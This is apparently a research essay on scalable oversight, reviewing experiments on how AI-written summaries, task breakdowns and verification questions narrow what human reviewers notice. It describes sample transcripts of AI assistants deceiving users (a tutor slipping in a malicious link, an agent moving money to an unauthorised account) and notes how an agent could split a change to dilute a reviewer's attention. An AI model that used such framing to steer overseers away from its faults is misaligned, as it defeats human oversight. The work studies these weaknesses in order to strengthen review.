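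Better AI systems should produce more framings of this kind, though that doesn't make them worse on balance. Suppose one agent omits something important in 20 of 100 tasks and the reviewer notices half of the omissions, so ten reach customers. Its successor omits something important in only five tasks, but the reviewer notices just one, so four reach customers. Customers are better off with the second agent, but the reviewer now catches one omission instead of ten, and the company would be wrong to rely on her if any of the remaining four could be a disaster.

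### From one's own ideas to other people's examples

The chess players thought of the smothered mate themselves, whereas an overseer gets the framing from the agent. In design research, examples from other people have been shown to have a similar influence. In four experiments in 1991, Jansson and Smith gave one group a design problem with an example solution and another group the problem alone. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those who had seen the example stayed closer to it, and that in a later experiment their designs were less flexible and less original. Jansson and Smith called this effect design fixation. People may copy features of an example even when those features don't suit the task.

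Examples can also interfere with memory. In research that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet cite, people who were given the names of some American states recalled fewer of the others than people who were given none. A checklist from an agent might likewise make it harder to think of what it omits, even if every item on it is useful.

### Do AI examples narrow people's ideas?

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues adapted the 1991 method to test Midjourney, an AI program that turns written descriptions into pictures. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a robot with 14 features that the researchers could count in the sketches. A third had no further help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use Midjourney.

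People who used the AI, Midjourney, copied more of the example than people who worked without help. The researchers' statistical model estimates that a typical sketch shared about 24% of the example's features without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. The AI group also had fewer, less varied and less original ideas on average, but the evidence for this is weaker. Under the model, there is a 76% probability that AI reduced the number of sketches and an 86% probability that it reduced their variety. Originality fell from 0.86 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop the researchers call negligible. Image search reduced the number and variety of sketches more than the AI did.

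The participants' prompts help explain the copying. About 44% of the prompts contained words from the written brief, and more than half asked for a robot or chatbot. Midjourney often returned friendly robots like the example, and people sketched those. In such cases, the participants supplied the framing and the AI returned it in more detail. An engineer could do much the same by reusing the wording of an agent's summary when asking that agent for further risks.

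Others got away from the robot but fixated on something else. One participant typed "goddess", got pictures of women's faces and drew three similar faces. The researchers call this fixation displacement. Their main measure counts only resemblance to the original robot, so it does not detect this displacement.

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found almost the opposite in a much larger experiment. They asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe, and collected 3,414 ideas. Each person first saw and ranked example ideas. In the control condition, all the examples came from people, mostly earlier participants in the same condition. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label.

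Seeing AI ideas did not affect how creative a person's own idea was. But people who saw many AI ideas produced, as a group, more varied ideas than people in the control condition. The effect size was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not, on a scale from −1 to 1. Seeing only a few AI ideas had a much smaller effect, and only when they were unlabeled.

### What could reconcile the results

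The two experiments compared AI with different alternatives. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues compared it with no help beyond the one example. In the experiment on everyday objects, people in the control condition saw examples from one another. Their ideas grew more alike as the experiment went on, and ChatGPT's suggestions interrupted that process. The results are compatible if any set of examples narrows people's thinking and an outside source can widen it again. An AI's list could then help a team of reviewers who already share a view of a program, but hinder a reviewer who would otherwise have started without examples.

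Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their participants only saw AI ideas, whereas people in many other experiments worked with an AI. Someone who asks for an idea, gets it and edits it may end up closer to it than someone who sees it in a mixed list. An overseer who works with an agent all day is more like the first person.

AI help can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser asked people to write eight-sentence stories, some alone and some with up to five story openings from an AI. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that independent judges found the AI-assisted stories more novel, especially those by less creative writers, but that these stories also resembled one another more.

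*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that an AI's training data acts like one large set of examples that all its users share. Designers who have never met can therefore converge by consulting the same model.

The same could happen in a company where every reviewer starts from the same agent's list of risks. Each reviewer might find more faults than before, but they would tend to miss the same ones. By the earlier formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth, five reviewers whose misses correlate at 0.2 are worth about 2.8 independent reviewers. If a shared list raises the correlation to 0.6, they are worth about 1.5. These correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for teams that review code with an agent.

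When the AI takes part also matters. In a 2026 experiment by Salas and Hosanagar, which the same article describes, people wrote captions for cartoons. The captions became more alike when AI helped produce them, but not when it helped choose among captions written by people. Hosanagar and Ahn compared ways of writing a story with AI and found that the stories were most alike when people gave the AI creative control. When people developed the idea and the AI wrote the draft, the stories were almost as varied as those written without AI. In one arrangement they tested, the AI created the story and a person approved it, which is close to how many developers now work with coding agents.

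People can widen the range of ideas again by changing how they prompt the model. In a study of ideas for reusing waste, after each answer people told a language model to tackle a different problem and propose a different solution. Its ideas then scored about as high for novelty as those of a human crowd. *Innovating with Generative AI* recommends asking the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a retired politician who has campaigned for libraries, but notes that some of these prompts work better than others. The people in the Midjourney experiment received no such instructions, and many just typed in the brief.

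### Professional designers

Most of these participants were students or volunteers, and experts may react differently. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports an experiment with 192 students and another with 120 professional designers. In both, people first sketched ideas for an advertisement or poster and then produced a final version. The researchers randomly assigned each person access to an AI image generator in the first stage, the second, both or neither.

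Professionals who had AI in the first stage tried 3.67 ideas on average, compared with 1.85 for those without it, and expert judges rated their sketches about 2.7 points higher for novelty on a seven-point scale. The paper concludes that AI freed designers from fixation at this stage. But designers took only about one idea forward, with or without AI, and novelty ratings don't measure how close that idea was to the AI's pictures. A designer who replaced her own first idea with the AI's could score well on novelty and be just as fixated as before.

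In the second stage, AI helped students from other subjects but not the experts. Experts who had AI only in this stage took about 15 minutes longer, without a clear gain in quality, and made more revisions (16.3 on average, against 13.0). The researchers attribute this to the experts' attachment to their established methods, which they call expertise fixation. The extra revisions could equally mean that the AI's pictures needed more correction.

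Under either explanation, the professionals did not simply accept the AI's output once they had their own design in progress. They were more open to it at the start, before they had committed to anything. An overseer also receives the AI's framing at the start, so her expertise may protect her less then than when she later examines the details. The experiment did not test this directly, since the designers were free to use whatever they liked and had no wrong idea to reject.

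### Finding errors is a different task

The designers and writers in these experiments were producing ideas, not looking for mistakes. A reviewer has the finished work in front of her and can recognise a fault she would never have thought of in advance. If the agent's summary directs her to the right file, it may help her see what is wrong there. Experiments on producing ideas are therefore a poor guide to how well people check what a framing includes.

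Studies of idea generation are probably a better guide to omissions. A reviewer who thinks of invoicing when the agent's list lacks it is doing much the same thing as a designer who thinks of a new design after seeing an existing one. Ashkinaze and colleagues, however, measured the diversity of a set of ideas by how far apart they were in meaning. A reviewer with ten unusual worries would score well on that measure and could still miss the one fault that matters.

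Chess comes closer, because a better move exists and players either find it or don't. But the players had to improve on a solution that worked, whereas an overseer has to discover that a solution doesn't work. A test could settle this by planting a fault in some code and giving engineers either a convincing summary that omits the fault along with the code, a visibly poor summary along with the code, or only the code. The engineers with the convincing summary should find the fault least often if the chess results carry over, and most often if a good summary saves them effort that they then spend on the rest of the code.

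Radiology offers the nearest evidence from people whose job is to find problems. Radiologists who spot one abnormality in an X-ray often miss a second one that they would have noticed had it been the only one, an effect called satisfaction of search. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the first finding may draw attention to features like itself, as the familiar move did in chess, though they note that researchers still disagree about the cause. The radiologists in that research found the first abnormality themselves, and it was real, whereas an overseer may start from an AI's finding that is wrong.

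## What a task breakdown leaves out

An overseer who works through a list of parts may never look at a part that the list omits, whereas a radiologist who misses a second abnormality still has the whole image in front of her. Psychologists studied how well people notice such omissions decades before AI systems began writing the lists. They used fault trees, which are diagrams that engineers use to estimate the risk of an accident.

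A fault tree begins with a failure, such as the escape of radioactive waste from a salt mine, and branches into the events that could cause it, such as a volcanic eruption or a badly sealed shaft. Engineers estimate how likely each event is and combine the estimates. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that somebody first has to decide, by educated intuition, which branches to draw, so the total is less objective than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls, and studying the other risks more carefully would not have revealed this one.

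### The car that would not start

In an experiment published in 1978, the same three psychologists showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car fails to start. The full tree had six branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. A seventh line covered all other problems. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many delays each line caused.

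Two other groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the six branches missing. The instructions said that the categories probably did not cover all possibilities, so the diagram had a line for other problems, where a student who thought of the ignition could count it. If the students had allowed for the missing branches, their estimate for that line would have matched the full-tree group's combined estimate for the same line and those branches.

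| Group | Branches removed | Estimate for "all other problems" | Estimate that would match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first pruned tree, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

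The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. Their results were a little better than that description implies. Students who saw the full tree gave 39.0 points to the three branches missing from the first pruned tree. Students who saw that pruned tree moved only 6.2 of those points, or 16%, to "other", while the mechanics moved 15.5 of 38.1, or 41%. With groups of 13 and 16 that difference is uncertain, and even the mechanics left more than half of the missing branches' points out of "other".

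The figures in the last column come from other people's estimates, not from garage records. Naming ignition trouble in the full tree may have led people to overestimate it, in which case the pruned tree did less harm than the table suggests. The experiment shows that the list changed people's estimates a great deal, but it can't show which list gave the better ones. That is already a problem for an overseer, because whoever writes the list has influenced her judgement before she examines anything.

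A second study repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure, from any cause, was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If this carries over to software, the same code change could look safer when an agent lists three risks than when it lists six.

The students estimated percentages on a questionnaire and had no car to inspect, while an engineer reviewing code can open any file. But she has to think of the file first. She may also get less of a prompt than the students did, since an agent's summary may not include a catch-all line for whatever it leaves out.

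### Why the missing branches don't come to mind

Psychologists have proposed several explanations. The first, called availability, is that people judge how common a cause is by how easily they can think of examples. The word "ignition" brings worn spark plugs to mind, but "all other problems" brings up few examples.

Another explanation is that the categories are ambiguous. With the ignition branch gone, someone who thinks of a spark plug may count it under "engine". On this account, people remember the missing causes but put them under the wrong branch. A third explanation is that people find the diagram credible and assume that whoever drew it would have included anything important.

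Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If credibility were the cause, warning reviewers that an agent's list could be incomplete might be enough. If the categories were the cause, the agent would need to define them better. If availability were the cause, reviewers would need help thinking of things not on the list, which is harder to provide.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the underestimate. They varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguity added to the error wherever the tree's designer could not remove the ambiguity. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility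 explained none of the underestimate.

This suggests that scepticism may not protect reviewers. An engineer can thoroughly distrust the agent and still not think of invoicing. The 1978 instructions had already told people that the list was probably incomplete.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers another explanation. A person dividing 100% among several categories may start with equal shares, then adjust too little for what she knows about the categories. Five studies found a bias towards equal shares, and the paper concludes that the earlier explanations cannot fully account for it.

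Equal shares can't fully explain the car result, though. The pruned trees had four lines, so each line would start at 25%. Someone who started there, believed that other problems caused 46.8% of the delays, and adjusted too little would have ended between 25% and 46.8%. The students ended at 14.0%, so they must have thought that little else could go wrong. Both effects could be at work, and the bias towards equal shares suggests a way to mislead people without omitting anything. If an agent divides the trivial part of a change into five items and puts the dangerous part into one, a reviewer may spread her attention over the six items more evenly than she should.

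### What knowledge and extra effort can do

People who know the subject do better. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the field gave more accurate estimates, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* likewise found that the pull towards equal shares weakens with knowledge, but leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit such estimates from others for a living, still showed it.

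Having people extend the tree themselves also helps. Dubé-Rioux and Russo reported in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988) that managers who did this first made a smaller error. This fits the availability explanation, because managers can easily recall causes they have just written down.

Asking people to name more missing causes can lead them to give those causes less weight. In the second experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who came up with more reasons for the failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Two further experiments traced this effect to people who knew relatively little about the subject. They relied on how easily reasons came to mind, while people who knew more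 relied on the reasons they had recalled.

If a company makes every reviewer name ten things missing from an agent's plan, the least experienced reviewers might therefore struggle after the third and conclude that the plan is nearly complete. Asking for two or three could work better, but nobody in these experiments reviewed a plan, and a share of 100% is different from a list of faults.

### When an AI divides the question

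The fault trees were drawings on paper, and the researchers had cut the branches deliberately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested what happens when an AI makes the breakdown and people fill in the parts it is unsure about. The method, subtask delegation, works as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits a question into subtasks.
2. It answers each subtask and rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1.
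3. The interface highlights every subtask with a confidence below 0.8, and a person has to answer it. The person may also override the other answers, but does not have to.
4. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

Nobody approves the final answer. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested later, the rater reviewed it.

The researchers tested the method on the questions the model was least confident about. They set some aside to tune their procedures, which left 122. Fifty-nine paid lay people took part, and the most common result for each question counted as its final result. On average, the model split a question into about nine subtasks and sent fewer than two to people.

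The table gives the number of questions answered correctly, calculated from the published percentages. The last column covers a slightly larger set that includes pilot rounds.

| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | With delegation | Model alone | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that take several searches (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 48.6% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
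| Specialist exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 32.6% |
| Logic and language puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 21.2% |
| Deception by an AI assistant (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5.4% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | 20.0% |

Delegation gained 10 percentage points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four) and 18 on HLE (two), but lost 41.7 on GPQA Diamond (five). The paper's introduction gives the change on deception as zero points, but zero was the accuracy, not the change. Compared with the accuracy of people working alone, that is a drop of 57 points on one of the three datasets, 17 on another and 100 on the third.

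FACTS Search is the best case for the method. Its questions chain several facts together, for instance by asking which politician joined a certain council in the year two other events happened. Each link is a separate search, so dividing the question loses nothing. The model often identified links it could not answer, and it sent nearly half of the subtasks to people, who could look them up. People and the model together did better than either alone, which is the goal of scalable oversight.

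The larger gain on QuALITY is weaker evidence about people, because they received almost none of the subtasks and the final score was the same as the model's own. The researchers suggest that the breakdown directed attention to the relevant passages of a long story. A simpler explanation is that the model answered the questions and the people were hardly involved.

Neither the model nor the unassisted people could answer any of the 11 HLE questions. Delegation led to correct answers on two, one about a single note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about the permeability of textiles. The researchers think the subtasks gave people a place to start looking, which is plausible, but two questions are very little evidence.

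### The question that disappeared

For the deception items, participants judged from a transcript of a conversation or task whether the AI assistant behaved suspiciously. In one, an AI tutor talked with a user about gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this item into ten subtasks on subjects such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover plants and keeping cats away, none of which dealt with what the tutor was trying to do.

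In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The breakdown had 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification, and the model answered all of them with high confidence and sent none to a person. In a third case, an assistant was promoting a false claim. That breakdown did include checking the claim, but the two subtasks sent to people were about sources and alternative motives, not about whether the assistant was deceiving anyone.

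The researchers argue that the model divided up the conversation's subject matter and left out the question it was meant to answer. The model's own results support this explanation. When it answered the original question directly, its most common answer across 20 attempts was right for 14 of the 17 items. It could usually tell whether there was suspicious behaviour, but its breakdown didn't prompt it or the participants to make that judgement.

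Delegation never produced a right answer on these 17 items, while unassisted people were right in 26 of 51 individual judgements. The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a score of zero. The result may instead reflect a peculiarity of the instructions that told GPT-5-mini how to split a question. The study used one model and one set of instructions, and a different prompt might have preserved the original question.

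A score of zero is also strange for another reason. If the model had read its ten answers about gardening and concluded each time that nothing was suspicious, it would have been right about any honest assistants among the 17. About a third of the transcripts in the full deception datasets were honest, so either these 17 happened to include none, or the combined answers often failed to address the question at all. The second kind of failure would be easy to spot in practice, for example when a manager asks whether an agent stole money and gets a report on spreadsheet columns.

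An omitted branch is harder to notice than a replaced question. One way to test a list is to suppose that every item on it has turned out well and ask whether the original worry could still be true. All ten gardening answers could be excellent while the tutor was still planting a malicious link, and anyone who asks will see that. The test helps less with the online shop. The engineer has to think of invoicing to see that an order might still go wrong, and the car experiment suggests that she may well not think of it.

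The breakdown removed human judgement from the deception questions, where it was most useful. In the study's main test set of 952 questions, unassisted people were right and the model wrong on 85. About a third of those (28) were deception questions, though deception made up only 19% of the test set. In the conversations with a tutor, people caught assistants that used social tricks, such as steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the model was better at catching technical threats, such as a disguised link.

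The confidence threshold could not prevent this. It sends a person the subtasks with low confidence scores, and a subtask the model never wrote has no score. A stricter threshold of 0.95 would only have sent people more questions about weeds.

### Steps and connections that go missing

A list of subtasks can cover all the subject matter and still omit the hard step. Some BIG-Bench items are logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out from several people's statements who is telling the truth or what follows. In some cases, GPT-5-mini translated each statement into formal logic with a confidence of 1.00, but the list had no subtask for solving the puzzle. That was left to the final step, which combined the subtask answers without human involvement.

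Delegation failed on most of the science questions for a related reason. It got only one GPQA Diamond question right, about a chemical synthesis in which each step follows from the last. The other 11 required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, such as reading a molecule's spectrum while working out its symmetry. On some of them, the model answered every subtask itself with a confidence of at least 0.90, and the final answer was still wrong. Lay people could hardly have corrected these errors, so this result is weak evidence of how well chemists would do.

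Engineers face the same problem in physical systems. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, and a single fire damaged all five because their electrical cables ran close together. Slovic and colleagues cite the fire as an example of a shared cause that experts failed to anticipate. An inspector working from a list of the five systems could have examined each one and found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how close their cables were to each other.

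Errors in how parts fit together probably matter more as agents take on longer tasks. An agent that changes a database, a form and a checkout page can make each part correct by itself while the three use different addresses as the main one. A reviewer who approves the parts one at a time will miss the error unless her list includes checking them together.

### Losing corrections without copying the AI

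Some evidence for delegation comes from the same study's test of Top-2 assistance, the two-answer form of Top-N. The assistance raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model got right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on questions it got wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, which the researchers call over-reliance.

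Delegation showed no such pattern. Accuracy was 35.8% when the model was right and 20.5% when it was wrong, and neither figure differed significantly from unassisted accuracy. The researchers think this suggests that people are less likely to copy the AI when they answer parts of a question than when they see candidate answers to the whole question.

Their explanation depends on what participants could see, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to the descriptions of the method and interface, participants saw the full breakdown with the model's proposed answer to each subtask, but according to the discussion of over-reliance, they answered subtasks without seeing the model's answers. If they did see the answers, something else must explain why they didn't copy them, possibly that the interface marked doubtful answers in orange and required people to supply their own. In Shi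 and colleagues' study, where raters found most subtasks already filled in, the correction rate fell sharply.

The absence of copying is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems. A person who copies the AI does well where the AI is right, so researchers look for a rise in accuracy there. But 14 of the 46 questions the model got right were the deception items on which delegation scored zero. On those items, the breakdown led to wrong answers that the model would not have given. Measuring only agreement with the AI's verdict would have shown no influence, even though the AI's framing had decided the outcome.

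It is hard to say how much of the failure was the people's fault. They could see the original question, and they could have overridden a confident answer about groundcover to object that the tutor was pushing a strange link. But the form had particular gaps for them to fill in, and the paper describes no way to add a subtask. So the study is mainly evidence about a procedure in which people cannot change the list. People in the car experiment could add to their list, on a line for other problems, but they made little use of it. An engineer with full access to the code is closer to their situation, unless her company's software turns the agent's breakdown into a form and treats a completed form as an approval, in which case she is closer to the people who could not change the list.

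### Changing the breakdown

The researchers propose several fixes. A program could identify the type of task and then, for deception, tell the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, such as whether its behaviour in each part of the conversation fits its stated goal. The model could be required to always include the step that determines the final answer. It could also write fewer subtasks, at most five or six, so that people don't lose track of how they fit together. Or, for deception, the interface could drop the subtasks and show the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

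None of these has been tested yet. The first would probably fix the gardening example, but it works only if someone already knows what kind of fault to look for. When the engineer asks for more delivery addresses, a program could not detect from the request alone that it raises a legal question about deleting old ones. Highlighting keeps the context, unlike subtasks, but it again lets an AI decide where people look. The rule about the final step seems the most useful of the four, because a reviewer can check whether the agent has followed it without knowing what is missing.

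Some tools let the user edit the AI's task breakdown. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents two such tools for analysing data with a language model. One shows the model's assumptions next to its code at each step, and the user can change either. The other divides the whole job into three editable phases: assumptions about the input and output, a plan, and the code. Eighteen people tried both tools and an ordinary chat interface. They reported more control with the editable tools and found it easier to intervene, correct the AI and verify its work.

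*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues), a later system for researchers, goes further by letting the user and the agent write a plan together, assign each step to one of them, and revise the plan after some steps are complete. In a lab study with 16 participants, this made the agent easier to steer than a chat interface did, without making the system harder to use.

Showing assumptions is an improvement over showing only results. An analyst who reads that the model has treated blank cells as zeros can object at once, whereas she might never have guessed it from a chart. But she can only object this way to assumptions she is shown. Users can most easily edit a step that is present but wrong, and their ratings of control and ease do not measure how often they added a step that the AI had left out. Editing a plan can make people feel more in control of it without making them more likely to notice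 a missing step.

The managers in the 1988 study had an advantage here because their task was to extend the tree. Most users of an editable plan can simply accept it as it stands. An interface could require users to add at least one thing before the agent starts, much as some tools make them answer questions about an AI's plan. Whether they would add something important or just type anything to get past the screen would depend on how well they know the work and how many plans they have already seen that day.

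## When the AI also guides the checking

A reviewer who doubts an AI's answer can look for evidence herself rather than just edit the answer, but the AI can also suggest what to look up. In the online shop example, the agent's summary ended with a few places to check. Researchers have tested what happens when people question an AI about its own answer, and when they research the answer online with or without a list of questions from the same AI.

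### Questioning the AI about its own answer

Early results were encouraging. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues tested people on four-choice exam questions on many subjects and, with a five-minute limit, on questions about 5,000-word stories. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with an AI assistant, which scored at most 66% by itself. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%.

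Participants described several ways of catching the assistant's mistakes. They asked for facts before asking for an answer, restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself, and requested quotes they could find in the story. They also became overconfident on the exam questions. When the group's combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

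In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts to see whether the questioning explained the gain. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the assistant.

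A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest among four choices will score about 57%, as the unassisted participants did. If she instead copies the assistant on the questions she doesn't know, and it is right on 57% of them, its score when simply asked, she will score 43 + 57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which matches the actual result. If the assistant did worse on the questions she found hard, she would score less, and some of the gain could then come from questioning it.

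The transcripts don't show that questioning was useless. People probably ask more about hard questions, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. The strategy also can't explain the result on the stories, which participants had no time to read in full. Conversation length made no difference on the stories, and people could check the assistant's quotes against the text.

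However, if people mostly either knew the answer or deferred to the assistant, the gain will shrink as models improve. The person in the calculation adds 18 points to the assistant's score of 57%. She would add about two points to an assistant that is right on 95% of questions, and none if it knew everything she knows. In that last case the pair would score 95%, and she would accept the assistant's answer on every question they got wrong.

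Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary experiment with questions whose answers lay people were unlikely to know. They taught 192 people the questioning techniques from the 2022 study and had each discuss four two-choice questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half also read arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate between models. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% after them, according to the extended version of the paper (2025). GPT-3.5 had scored 75% when the researchers asked it directly, so people would have done better by accepting those answers.

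Questioning the model sometimes worked. GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong on one question per participant, and people got 72 of those 192 questions right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, about a fifth of the 192, people noticed a contradiction in its answers, pieced together the right answer from the information it gave, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

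### Twenty minutes of research

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the internet. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Each question went as follows:

1. The participant read the question and used a slider to show how likely each answer was.
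2. She read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, with its reasoning. The researchers had warned her that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong. Its answers were correct on 36 of the 48 questions.
3. If she was in the half of participants who received extra help, she also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to help her test the answer, each with a priority.
4. She moved the slider again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

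One item asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4's list gave high priority to the meanings of two Lojban words and low priority to whether its answer had overlooked a better translation. The researchers had told GPT-4 to list anything important that its answer had not mentioned.

The list did not improve accuracy. People with it were right on 73% of questions and people without it on 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, participants were on average no more accurate than if they had accepted all of its answers.

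The list may even have lowered scores at first. Among the 67 people in the first wave of the study, those with the list scored 72% and those without it scored 74%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 39 in the second wave, the scores were 75% with the list and 74% without it. Between the waves, the researchers had added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and dropped an instruction to spend leftover time verifying claims in the AI's answer. Either change could have removed the effect, or the second wave may have been too small to reveal it.

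Part of the problem was the quality of the lists. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 28 of its 72 suggestions (39%) likely to point a non-expert's research in a helpful direction. The average was 55% for the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. The lists were best for surgery, with 10 useful suggestions out of 18, and worst for Lojban, with 4 out of 18.

Every list contained at least one useful suggestion, so participants could in principle have found the right answer. But they had only 20 minutes for six questions, or just over three minutes each, and many of the questions would have taken much longer to research properly.

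### When finding nothing counts as support

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and still more confident after doing research that was supposed to expose errors. This happened with and without the list, and even when the answer was wrong.

The participants' written explanations suggest why. One person who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Another worked through the suggested questions to see whether the results agreed with the AI, and they did. Recchia and colleagues found that people commonly took it as support for the AI when they found nothing that specifically contradicted it.

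But finding no contradiction is good evidence for the AI's answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose a participant starts with 75% confidence in the AI, or odds of 3 to 1. If the AI is wrong, a search in the right place has an 80% chance of revealing the error. If the AI is right, no search finds a contradiction. Finding nothing is then five times as likely when the AI is right, so her odds should rise to 15 to 1, or 94%. If she checks only the points the AI raised, and this would reveal an error 10% of the time when the AI is wrong, her odds should rise to only 3.3 to 1, or 77%.

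In both cases, the participant works for 20 minutes and finds no contradiction. To know how much that should reassure her, she has to judge how good her search was. That is hard in a field she doesn't know, and harder when the AI has chosen where she looks. Likewise, the engineer could check every place the agent suggested, find the code correct in all of them and feel much more confident, although she has learned almost nothing about invoicing.

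Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Their results fit this, but rising confidence alone doesn't prove it, because a careful person who looks for errors and finds none should become slightly more confident, even if the AI is wrong. The procedure as a whole should be judged by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and it did this to some extent. From the first estimate to the last, the odds people gave to the AI's answer rose by a factor about twice as large when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

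The list also didn't make people more likely to believe wrong answers. The two groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, and the group with the list moved less far when it was right. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that AI-written questions lead people to accept the AI's errors. Recchia and colleagues think the list may have added to people's mental load and led them to follow it mechanically. The group without the list is also not a clean comparison. It had read a step-by-step answer full of claims to check, so the AI's output probably guided what both groups checked.

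A better comparison would be with people who never saw an AI answer. The researchers recruited ten such people, without random assignment, and had them answer the questions using only web searches. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people in the main experiment, whose scores stayed close to GPT-4's own. But scores among the ten varied much more. Two got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than anyone in the main experiment, and two others got only 24 and 28.

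Ten people are too few to settle much, and the best two may just have been exceptional researchers. But the pattern would make sense if an AI's answer helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones. A company that already has GPT-4's answers would probably gain more from the people who researched without them, even though the averages were about the same.

The participants were mostly lay people working on subjects chosen to be hard for them, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Recchia and colleagues say the effect may be weaker where evaluation is easier, for instance when the judges are experts. An engineer can also run the code. If it crashes, she will see that the agent's summary is wrong even if she wasn't looking for errors, but she still has to choose a test that involves an invoice.

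### Explanations that select the evidence

An AI can also guide checking by selecting which parts of the evidence a person reads. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims were written by other people to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. Two more groups saw other combinations.

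| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |

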